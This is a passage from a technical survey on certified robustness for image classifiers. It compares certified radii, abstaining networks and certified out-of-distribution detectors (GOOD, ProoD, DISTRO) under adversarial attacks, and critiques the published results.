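On ordinary traffic signs, Franco and colleagues got results similar to those for MNIST. They used four small networks trained on ten classes of German signs. In a case they describe as typical, requiring a small certified radius lowers the share of correct predictions from 90% to 80% and the share of wrong ones from 8% to 2%. This removes 75% of the errors and 11% of the correct predictions. About 2.4% of the remaining predictions are wrong, compared with 8.2% before.

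The required radius can be very small. At a radius of about 0.003, the ordinary convolutional network had certified correct predictions for roughly 75% of images and certified wrong predictions for about 1%. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a ball of radius 0.003 around a stored image contains no other 8-bit image. A certificate at this radius therefore doesn't protect against changes to a stored image, but it still helps predict whether the classification is right.

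Franco and colleagues then changed the signs. They blurred them, rotated them by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or rescaled them by a factor between 0.1 and 1. Each cell gives the AUC for separating correct from wrong predictions by certified radius, followed by the network's accuracy:

| Network | Unchanged | Blurred | Rotated | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained against attacks | 87.7% / 90.8% | 82.4% / 85.7% | 77.2% / 71.9% | 54.4% / 38.6% |
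| Convolutional, ordinary | 85.7% / 92.7% | 79.7% / 91.7% | 69.0% / 63.8% | 50.9% / 38.6% |
| Fully connected, 610 units | 75.8% / 85.4% | 69.3% / 80.2% | 66.5% / 59.7% | 49.6% / 24.9% |
| Fully connected, 210 units | 81.4% / 84.8% | 66.9% / 77.9% | 70.4% / 59.0% | 53.1% / 27.4% |

The radius is therefore least informative where errors are most common. On rescaled signs, the best network misclassified 61% of images, and its radii distinguished correct from incorrect predictions little better than chance. A filter that accepted the same share of correct and incorrect predictions would leave the error rate among accepted images at 61%.

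The scaling test is harsh, since a factor of 0.1 would leave a sign about three pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image, too small for anyone to recognize. The AUC also compares rescaled signs only with one another. If rescaling shrinks every radius, a threshold chosen on unchanged signs would reject most rescaled ones, whether or not they were classified correctly, which is safe but not very useful. Rejection rates at a fixed threshold would show whether this happens, but the AUC doesn't measure them.

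Franco and colleagues conclude that the AUC falls in proportion to accuracy, but the link looks looser than that. Blur lowered the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy by only one point but its AUC by six. The smallest network was 19 points less accurate on rotated signs than on blurred ones, yet its AUC was higher on the rotated signs.

### Radius compared with confidence

A certified radius takes much longer to compute than the network's confidence, so it is only worth using if it exposes more errors. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) compared confidence with an estimated radius, the smallest FGSM step that changes the prediction. This estimate can be larger than the true radius, so an input that passes the threshold is not guaranteed to be robust within that radius.

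The radius detected errors better than confidence did on CIFAR-10, but worse on ImageNet. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the AUC for detecting errors was 92.6% with the radius and 89.8% with confidence. Yan and Weng then retrained the network to push correctly classified training images away from the decision boundary and pull misclassified ones towards it, which raised the AUC for the radius to 95.9%. Rejecting 95% of the errors with the retrained network's radius would also reject 14% of the correct predictions, compared with 59% when using the ordinary network's confidence. On ImageNet, the retrained network's radius had an AUC of 84.7%, below the 86.4% for an ordinary network's confidence.

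Yan and Weng also tested their method on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, after tuning it on clean images only. The certified radius beat the other scores on every kind. This is more encouraging than the traffic-sign results, but the comparison doesn't show whether the radius did well in absolute terms.

Larger radii don't necessarily make a better filter. In one of Yan and Weng's experiments, training against attacks raised the median radius of correct predictions from 0.0009 to 0.0033 and that of wrong ones from 0.00017 to 0.00049, but the AUC stayed at about 82%. In another, on a different network, the same kind of training raised the AUC from 92.6% to 95.5%. Such training also helped slightly on Franco and colleagues' unchanged traffic signs.

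For smoothed classifiers, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found very little correlation between the certified radius and the confidence score, and some images with large radii had low confidence. An operator who checks both might therefore catch errors that either alone would miss, provided both are informative on those inputs.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that don't

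Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples have small certified radii, but the Shadow Attack produced misclassified CIFAR-10 images with larger average radii than natural images. Both results are right because the attacks have different aims.

Suppose an attack moves an image $x$ in a straight line to $x'$, and the prediction last changes at a point $b$. The certified radius of $x'$ cannot exceed $\|x' - b\|$, the distance by which the attack overshot the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the total change small, so it tends to stop shortly after $b$. HopSkipJump repeatedly returns to the boundary. Examples from both attacks therefore have small certified radii, and a threshold on the radius catches them easily.

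FGSM takes a step of fixed size, so it may end far beyond the decision boundary. If the boundary lies 0.02 away in the direction of the attack, a step of 0.05 ends 0.03 beyond it and a step of 0.1 ends 0.08 beyond. This fits the MNIST results, where the larger step gave examples that were harder to reject. Overshooting may also explain why rejection nearly failed on CIFAR-10, without assuming any "holes". A step of 0.1 is about six times the average certified radius of correctly classified digits on the MNIST network, but nearly sixty times that of correctly classified images on the CIFAR-10 network.

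An attacker who knows about the threshold can look for an image well inside the region of a wrong class, as the Shadow Attack does.

The threshold does force such an attacker to make a larger change. If a system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least $\tau$, two accepted inputs with different predictions must be more than $2\tau$ apart, because otherwise their certified regions would overlap. With $\tau = 0.01$, an attacker who starts from an accepted digit has to change at least one pixel by more than 0.02, or about five brightness steps. This guarantee holds against every attack. But five steps are easy to hide in a photograph, and a much higher threshold would reject too many correct inputs. On the MNIST network, a threshold of 0.016 rejected 24% of correct digits.

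### Whether the distribution of radii would expose an attacker

Liu and colleagues foresaw attackers who aim for large radii. They believe adversarial examples with large radii are hard to find on an accurate network, and they propose a further defence based on the distribution of radii. They argue that if the radii of correctly classified inputs follow a normal distribution, an attacker must produce radii that are both large enough and normally distributed, which is much harder.

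Their algorithm keeps a window of the 50 most recent inputs that it considers valid. It accepts a new input with radius $r$ if

$$r \ge 0.014 \quad \text{or} \quad p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} \le 0.001,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the p-values of a test for normality before and after the new input enters the window. A sharp fall in the p-value means that the new radius fits the normal curve badly.

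Joining the two conditions with "or" defeats the purpose of the distribution test. The rule accepts any input with a radius of at least 0.014 without checking the distribution, so an attacker who achieves a large radius avoids the test meant to catch him. The test affects only inputs with smaller radii, which the rule still accepts if they pass.

In the experiment, adding the distribution test let in adversarial examples when the inputs were shuffled. Liu and colleagues used 100 valid digits, one misclassified digit and 400 adversarial examples from the four ordinary attacks. With the radius condition alone, the system accepted 87 valid digits and nothing else. When the groups arrived one after the other, adding the distribution test raised this to 97 valid digits and still let in no adversarial examples. When they shuffled the inputs, the system accepted 95 valid digits on average and apparently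 28 adversarial examples, although their sentence could also mean that it rejected only 28. None of the attacks aimed for a large certified radius.

Replacing "or" with "and" would not be enough either. An attacker who needs only one success can choose an image whose radius is close to the average, and one such value among 50 does not make a distribution look less normal. The test would be better at detecting a large number of similar attacks.

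The premise that the radii are normally distributed is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues count 25 of their 34 networks as meeting it, but at least 12 of the p-values in their table are below their stated 5% threshold. Even when a network passes the normality test, 100 images are too few to rule out other distributions. In later experiments with exact verification, Bosman and colleagues found that log-normal distributions fitted most ordinary MNIST networks. Even a correct distribution for ordinary inputs would change when fog or a new camera changes the inputs, and the rejection test could then wrongly flag those inputs as attacks.

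Cullen and colleagues concede that operators might use radii to rank inputs by risk. They ask how a radius should inform other parts of an organisation's security, such as screening rules and human operators. Ranking is a more modest use than automatic acceptance, because a large radius only moves an input down the inspection list.

### Networks that abstain near boundaries

A network can also do the rejecting itself. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output, written $\bot$, which means that the network declines to answer. Suppose the network predicts class $j$ with score $y_j$, and each score $y_i$ can change by at most $K_i$ per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. The score of the new output is

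$$y_\bot = \max_{i \neq j}\big(y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\big).$$

The score $y_\bot$ is the strongest rival's score plus the most that it could rise and class $j$ could fall within distance $\epsilon$. If $y_j$ is higher than $y_\bot$, no rival can overtake class $j$ within that distance, so the prediction is certified at radius $\epsilon$. Otherwise the network abstains. For example, take three classes with scores 5, 3 and 1, each of which can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, $y_\bot$ is $3 + 4 \times 0.3 = 4.2$, and the network returns the top class. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, $y_\bot$ is 5.4, and the network abstains.

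Leino and colleagues call these networks GloRo Nets and train them by treating $\bot$ as an ordinary class that is never the right answer. This penalises both mistakes and predictions too close to a boundary. The bounds $K_i$ don't depend on the input, so an engineer computes them once after training. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 then took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

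Rejecting inputs that lack a certificate also rejects many that the network would classify correctly. The CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of test images correctly but only 58.4% both correctly and with a certificate, so it would decline to answer about 24% of the images it would otherwise get right. By the same calculation, the newer Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues would decline 12%.

Some of these refusals are unnecessary. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, it may not matter which of the two the network names. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) describes variants that certify a set of top classes or allow confusion within chosen groups of classes. These variants abstain only when they can't prove this weaker property.

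Abstention rejects inputs close to a decision boundary, which may or may not include a given outlier. Leino and colleagues say that a network would ideally abstain only on inputs unlike the data. Such a network would answer on ordinary inputs, but it could also answer on some unusual ones. An outlier deep inside a class's region still receives that class label and a valid certificate.

However, using one bound for the whole input space may help reject some outliers. In the earlier example of nearly flat scores, an outlier's lead could fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, and a traffic sign's by at most 500. A global bound would have to allow for 500 everywhere, so the outlier's certified radius would shrink from 0.05 to 0.0001, while the sign's would remain 0.01. A GloRo Net should therefore abstain on outliers with no clearly leading class. Outliers with a large lead, such as those far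 out along a ray, would still pass. Leino and colleagues tested only ordinary and attacked images, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

Passing a rejected image to another certified network would rarely help, judging by the results of Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) in *CTBENCH*. They trained MNIST networks with six certified training methods and counted how many of the six could correctly classify and certify each of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. All six failed on 452 images, whereas the expected number would have been practically zero if their failures were independent. The average network failed on about 619 images, so nearly three quarters of its failures were shared by all the others. Some images seem to be hard for every network of this kind, so a person or a different sort of sensor would be a better backup.

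### Cheaper radii for incoming inputs

Randomized smoothing can certify large networks, but it runs the network thousands of times for every input, which is too slow for a moving car. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image how the original network would classify noisy copies of it. The surrogate's training targets come from running the full sampling procedure once on the training images. A new image then needs only one run of the surrogate.

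The surrogate can be overconfident, so Park and colleagues correct it with a separate set of calibration images. For each of these, they compare the vote share that the surrogate predicts for its top class with a lower bound on the true share. They then choose a margin $\delta$ large enough to cover the overestimate on nearly all of the images. If $q$ is the predicted share for a new input, its certified radius is

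$$\tilde R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta).$$

With high probability, this radius is no larger than the true radius. If it is positive, the surrogate predicts the same class as the smoothed classifier with that same probability. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and the computation saved made up for the initial computation after about 100,000 inputs.

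As with the proxy of Zargarbashi and colleagues, this guarantee does not extend to inputs from a different source than the calibration images. For an outlier, the surrogate may be wrong by far more than $\delta$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the surrogate predicts a vote share of 0.95. The stated radius is 0.64. If the true share is only 0.6, the true radius is 0.13, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would accept an input that it should reject. Full sampling avoids this problem because its error bound holds for each input separately, whatever its source. An operator who expects outliers could use the surrogate to reject inputs quickly and run full sampling only on those that pass, though this would give up much of the saving.

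Another way to save time is to estimate robustness statistically instead of proving it. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) proposes a score for language models, which are too large for formal verifiers. The score estimates how rarely perturbations within a ball around the input violate the robustness requirement. It can flag an input when many nearby perturbations cause errors, but a high score doesn't rule out a single harmful perturbation that an attacker would look for.

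### Certified training on corrupted images

A network that classifies a smudged digit correctly is more useful than one that rejects it. Mao and colleagues tested whether certified training helps networks do this, using MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST test set with 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digit recognisable. They compared six certified training methods with two adversarial training methods and an ordinary network. None of the networks was trained on these corruptions. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

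Mao and colleagues report that certified training improved on ordinary training except on the brightness corruption, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training did especially well on images reduced to the digit's outlines, while adversarial training did better on images with a stripe across them. Elsewhere they write that certified training either helps a lot or does considerable harm, depending on the corruption, so brightness may be only the clearest of several failures. They found a consistent pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

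The failure on brightness is striking because a uniform change in brightness is a simple outlier. Mao and colleagues suspect that some corruptions conflict with adversarial robustness. This may be because training against every perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball favors small absolute weights but doesn't favor positive and negative weights that cancel, which would protect a unit from uniform brightening.

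Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on corrupted images. The test was unlikely to show a strong link on MNIST because the six methods had almost the same certified accuracy, between 93.6% and 94.0% at radius 0.3 and between 98.2% and 98.5% at radius 0.1. Tripling the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 also made little difference for most corruptions. An engineer choosing a network for bad weather would therefore learn more from testing it on bad-weather images than from comparing certified accuracies.

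## Certified bounds for outlier detection

A detector that rejects low-confidence images works well on unaltered outliers if the network was trained with outlier exposure. But this training lowers confidence only at the outliers themselves, so an attacker may still find a nearby point where confidence is high.

### How small changes defeat detectors

The attacker changes the outlier's pixels in the direction that raises confidence fastest, moves any result that has left the permitted ball back into it, and repeats this many times. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tried this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. The outliers were photographs of house numbers, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. The AUC fell from 97.6% to 3.7%, so in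 about 96% of pairs the network was more confident on an altered house number than on an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph.

Newer detectors that work on already trained networks are also vulnerable. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio attacked five of them on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six sets of outliers. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the AUCs were between 53% and 70%. At 8/255, plain confidence had an AUC of 3.8%, and the best of the five reached 17.9%.

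An attacker can also lower the model's confidence on ordinary images so that the system rejects them. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this reduced the AUC of plain confidence to 27.9%. The detector certificates described below cover only attacks on outliers, so they don't rule out these false alarms.

One defence is to train the network on attacked outliers, as in Hein and colleagues' method ACET, which penalises the highest confidence an attack can find. But ACET's published AUCs under attack on CIFAR-10 range from about 4% to 99%, depending on the network, the attack, and the outliers used for training and testing. Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and a related method, ATOM, were much less robust than earlier tests had suggested, and sometimes had almost no robustness when retrained.

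Attacks on detectors are hard to run well because training makes confidence nearly constant around outliers. If all units in a layer output zero, small changes to the image don't affect the scores, so the attack has no direction to follow. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a random starting point in the ball often landed in such a flat region, where the attack failed even though confidence might be high elsewhere in the ball. A proven upper bound on confidence avoids this problem.

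### Bounding confidence over a ball

The certificates in earlier sections prove that the predicted class keeps a positive lead, but they don't limit how large that lead can become. A digit classifier might predict class 7 everywhere in a ball around an image of a shoe, while its confidence rises from 30% at the centre to 99% near the edge. A certificate for an outlier detector therefore has to bound the lead from above.

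Let $\overline d_{kl}(z)$ be an upper bound on $f_k - f_l$ over the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an outlier $z$, with $\overline d_{kk} = 0$. The network's confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most

$$u(z) = \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\overline d_{kl}(z)}}.$$

If $u(z)$ is below the detector's acceptance threshold, no change of up to $\epsilon$ can get $z$ accepted.

A small network shows how interval bound propagation computes this bound. It has two inputs, two classes and two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The lead of class A over class B is $2(h_1 + h_2)$. At the outlier $(0.5, 0.5)$ both units output zero, so confidence is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6:

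| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lead of class A | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Highest confidence | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The bounds on the separate units are exact, but their sum is too large. The first unit reaches 0.2 only at $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the second only at $(0.6, 0.6)$. When both units are active, their outputs sum to $2x_1 - 1$, which cannot exceed 0.2.

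With an acceptance threshold of 0.65, the system will reject every altered version of this outlier, but the interval bound cannot prove it. Splitting the ball at $x_2 = 0.5$ makes the proof possible here. In each half, one unit can reach only 0.1, so the lead is at most 0.6 and confidence is below 0.65. Larger networks may need very many such splits.

Subtracting the class scores before applying the intervals also tightens the bound. Suppose the two scores were $3(h_1+h_2)$ and $h_1+h_2$. Bounding them separately would give a lead of up to 1.2, because this combines the highest value of the first with the lowest value of the second. Subtracting first gives 0.8 again. Bitterwolf and colleagues subtract first for every pair of classes in the last layer.

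A detector with this guarantee doesn't need to compute a certificate for each incoming image, so an attacker has no certificate to spoof. If testers have proved that the network's confidence is low for every altered version of an outlier, the usual confidence check will reject them all. However, the proof applies only to the outliers that were tested, and its value for other outliers depends on how similar they are to the ones tested.

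### GOOD: training for low confidence around outliers

On a network trained in the ordinary way, the interval bound on confidence is useless, and the guaranteed AUC is zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore include the bound in training. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), adds the following loss for each training outlier:

$$L(z;\epsilon) = \log\left(\frac{m^2}{2} + 1\right), \quad m = \max_{k,l}\, \overline d_{kl}(z).$$

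The loss is zero only if the bounds prove that all class scores are equal throughout the ball. Early in training, $m$ can be enormous, but the logarithm keeps it from overwhelming the ordinary classification loss. At $m = 1{,}000$, the loss is only about 13. For small $m$, the loss is close to $m^2/2$, so reducing $m$ further still lowers it. Bitterwolf and colleagues gradually increase the radius of the ball and the weight of this loss, because the bounds otherwise make training unstable.

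The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs of a wide range of subjects. Even after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images, it contained pictures of cars, dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes. A network can't have low confidence around a picture of a dog in the outlier set and high confidence on a similar dog in CIFAR-10. Requiring low confidence for every outlier during training therefore also lowers confidence on ordinary images.

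Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the worst-case loss only to the outliers in each batch that are easiest to bound. In GOOD-80, these make up 80% of the batch's outliers, or 102 of 128. For the other 26, the loss penalises the lead at the image itself, as in outlier exposure, and not over the ball around it. GOOD-100 applies the worst-case loss to every outlier.

These are some of the results, with the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design in brackets:

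| Training data and ℓ∞ radius | Version | Accuracy | Outliers | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GOOD-100 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | GOOD-100 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers, 0.03 | GOOD-100 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD-80 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
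| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD-100 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for the house-number network, whose ordinary images look very different from the outliers. On CIFAR-10, moving from GOOD-80 to GOOD-100 raises the guaranteed AUC by 12 points but lowers the clean AUC by 16.

No attack within the radius can push GOOD-80's AUC below 42.3%. This is still better than outlier exposure, whose AUC on the same outliers fell to 11.0% under an attack, and a stronger attack could only reduce it further. But a detector that gave every image the same score would have a guaranteed AUC of 50%, with ties counted as half, so the guaranteed AUC is only meaningful alongside the clean AUC.

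Letters are the main exception. GOOD-100 was trained without letters, yet its average confidence on them was only 27%, compared with 98% on digits. An ordinary network averaged 92% on letters. However, the method could prove almost nothing about letters over balls of radius 0.3. Its limitations may not fully explain this, since changes of this size can make one digit look like another to people and can presumably make some letters look like digits too.

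GOOD lowers accuracy much less than the certified training described in earlier sections. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 for interval training at 2/255, a slightly smaller radius than their own. GOOD probably loses less accuracy because it only requires the network to be nearly constant around outliers, while ordinary certified training requires stable predictions around images that the network also has to tell apart.

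GOOD also loses accuracy because it needs a fairly shallow network, since interval bounds become very loose in deep ones. A comparison with a network of the same design doesn't show this loss. Common deeper networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and therefore 10,000 pairs of scores to bound, accuracy stayed below 25%.

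### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

Meinke and colleagues avoid this cost by certifying only a small second network. Their method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a discriminator that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input comes from the training source. As described earlier, $q(x)$ pulls the class probabilities towards $1/K$. No classifier can assign a class a probability above 1, so the combined confidence anywhere in the ball around an outlier $z$ is at most

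$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} q(z').$$

If there are ten classes and $q$ is provably at most 0.3 throughout the ball, confidence there cannot exceed 37%, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output. The bound therefore holds for any classifier design.

The discriminator computes a single score $g(x)$ and converts it into a probability with $q = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Its training minimises

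$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\overline g(z_s)}\big),$$

where the $x_r$ are ordinary images, the $z_s$ are outliers and $\overline g(z_s)$ is the interval bound on $g$ over the ball around $z_s$. Only the outliers get a worst-case bound, since the aim is to keep them from looking ordinary. One bound per outlier is enough, however many classes there are. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities.

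This training treats ordinary images and outliers as equally common, which tends to make $q$ too low for ordinary images. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$ to $g$, which multiplies the odds $q/(1-q)$ by $e^{\Delta}$. On CIFAR-10 they use $\Delta = 3$, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

The correction improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. For example, an outlier might have a proven bound of 0.3 on $q$, while an ordinary image has $q = 0.6$ and the classifier assigns it a class with probability 0.9. Without the correction, the ordinary image has a combined confidence of 58%, above the outlier's limit of 37%. With $\Delta = 3$, the ordinary image's confidence rises to 87%, but the outlier's limit rises to 91%, so the outlier is no longer guaranteed to have the lower confidence.

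Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, retraining GOOD on the same new set of outliers. For house numbers, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
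| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The discriminator alone gives the strongest guarantee but detects unaltered outliers poorly. Joining it to the classifier raises the clean AUC by 26 points and lowers the guaranteed AUC by 12.

ProoD's guaranteed and attacked AUCs differ by less than one point, so its robustness is known almost exactly. For GOOD-80, the gap is 33 points. Meinke and colleagues suspect that GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker has to raise the score of an essentially random class. GOOD-80 may therefore be more robust than ProoD, but nobody has proved it.

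On CIFAR-100, ProoD kept an ordinary accuracy of 77%, but its guaranteed AUC did not exceed about 23% on any set of outliers. It did better on large photographs of nine types of animal from ImageNet, where its accuracy was 97% and its guaranteed AUC was 67% with aircraft as the outliers, 66% with cars and 58% with flowers. Flowers are harder because some of the animal photographs show insects on flowers.

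### ProoD's guarantee far from the data

The discriminator also keeps confidence from rising to 100% along a ray, as it does in ordinary ReLU networks. Meinke and colleagues achieve this by making every weight in the discriminator's output layer negative. The argument has three steps:

1. Far enough along the ray $\beta x$, the input stays in one linear region, where the discriminator's last hidden layer outputs $\beta Ux + d$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$.
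2. A ReLU never outputs a negative value, so no entry of $Ux$ can be negative. Otherwise the corresponding output would eventually fall below zero.
3. If $Ux$ is not zero, at least one output grows without limit. Its negative weight pushes $g$ towards minus infinity, so $q$ tends to 0 and the combined confidence to $1/K$.

The condition that $Ux$ is not zero held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

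GOOD has no such proof, because it uses an ordinary ReLU network. But in one experiment that scaled a single image by growing factors, its confidence also fell to $1/K$. This is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which does not cover the case where all classes have identical rows in the last region. GOOD's training rewards flat scores around outliers, which may produce such rows.

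### Certificates from smoothing

The experiment with the scaled image comes from Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, who also derive a confidence bound that works for any network. They average the class probabilities over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average probability of a class can change by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Let $p$ be the highest average probability at $x$. If $p > 1/2$, confidence is at most

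$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

everywhere within the ℓ2 radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $p = 0.6$, the bound is 0.80 within a radius of 0.03. But once $p$ exceeds about 0.66, the bound is above 1 and says nothing.

The worst-case argument behind ordinary smoothing gives a tighter bound. Within distance $r$, an average probability of $p$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$. In the example, this bound is 0.69 instead of 0.80. It never exceeds 1, and it also holds when $p$ is below one half.

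Franco, Korth and colleagues use their bound to compute a "guaranteed AUC" for the ℓ2 norm, but the name is misleading. They rank both ordinary images and outliers by the upper bound. Because the bound rises with $p$, the order is the same as ranking by $p$ without any attack. A real guarantee would require comparing each outlier's upper bound with an ordinary image's score, with no bound applied to that score.

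They also give every image with $p \le 1/2$ a score of zero. For an outlier, this counts as near-perfect detection, although an attacker may still be able to raise its confidence. For example, with $p = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, a change of 0.06 to the image could raise $p$ to as much as 0.49.

On CIFAR-10, ATOM had a clean AUC of 98.8% and a supposedly guaranteed ℓ2 AUC of 97.2%, but an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.01 reduced its AUC to 44.7%. The different norms could explain some of this gap. But in a second experiment, Franco, Korth and colleagues report a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC of 97.6% for ATOM and an attacked AUC of 62.8% at the same radius. These figures cannot both be right, because a guaranteed AUC can't be higher than an attacked one.

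The detector DISTRO uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the image before ProoD's classifier sees it. It keeps ProoD's discriminator, so it inherits the valid ℓ∞ guarantee. The denoiser mainly helps with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 73% for DISTRO and 3% for ProoD. Certified accuracy for smoothing with $\sigma = 0.12$, counting any radius above zero, was 83% for DISTRO and 34% for ProoD.

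The smoothing detector of Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio combines the median score of 25 noisy copies of an input with a bonus for stable scores. It has no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks. Under attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the AUC of plain confidence from 3.8% to 52.7%, and the best version of the detector reached 58.8%. This is a large improvement, but a detector with an AUC near 50% is of little use.

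Here too, the amount of noise sets a trade-off between clean and attacked AUC. For one version of the detector, a standard deviation of 0.025 gave a clean AUC of 91.2% and an attacked AUC of 18.9% at 8/255. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the attacked AUC rose to 50.5%, but the clean AUC fell to 58.8%.

The main attack raised the underlying score of the image without noise, not the smoothed score the detector uses. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio also attacked the detector itself, using five noisy copies at 4/255, and found this attack weaker. This result is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

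The smoothing argument could also certify an upper bound on the median score. Suppose a share $s$ of an outlier's noisy copies have scores above $t$. If the outlier moves an ℓ2 distance $r$, that share becomes at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s) + r/\sigma)$. The median can exceed $t$ only if the share reaches one half, which requires $s$ to be at least $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$. For $r = \sigma$ this is 16%, so the median anywhere within distance $\sigma$ of the outlier is at most the score that 16% of the original outlier's noisy copies exceed.

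With only 25 copies, however, the certified radius would be tiny. At 99.9% confidence, the highest of the 25 scores can serve as the bound only up to $r = 0.7\sigma$, which is 0.07 at the main experiments' noise level of 0.1. By comparison, an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.43 in ℓ2 distance. The bonus for stable scores would need a separate bound.

### The methods compared

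Franco, Korth and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same eight sets of outliers for CIFAR-10, including two of synthetic noise. The table gives average AUCs and the difference in accuracy from an ordinary network, which classified 95.0% of images correctly. All attacks had an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01:

| Method | Norm and radius of the guarantee | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Accuracy, difference in points |
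|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0% | +0.5 |
| ACET | None | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% | −3.5 |
| ATOM | None | 98.8% | 44.7% | 0% | −2.7 |
| GOOD-80 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% | −4.9 |
| ProoD | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% | +0.5 |
| DISTRO | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% | +0.5 |

The networks differ in design, so small differences in accuracy mean little. GOOD loses about five points, mostly because its network is shallower. ProoD offers about the same guarantee without that loss.

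DISTRO has an advantage over ProoD only in attacked AUC. DISTRO's worst-case AUC could lie between 59.5% and 83.2%, and the random noise it adds to each image makes ordinary attacks less effective. When Franco, Korth and colleagues retrained both methods on the same network design, DISTRO had the higher attacked AUC (71.7% compared with 64.6%), but ProoD had the higher guaranteed AUC (63.4% compared with 59.9%).

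An operator may still be unable to set a useful threshold when the guaranteed AUC is 60%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the proofs for ProoD and DISTRO did not rule out that every outlier could be altered to pass. For GOOD-80, the proofs limited this share to 72% on average, but the average would be higher without the sets of synthetic noise. Meinke and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no method could give a useful guarantee at this threshold.

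### Certifying the rate of false alarms

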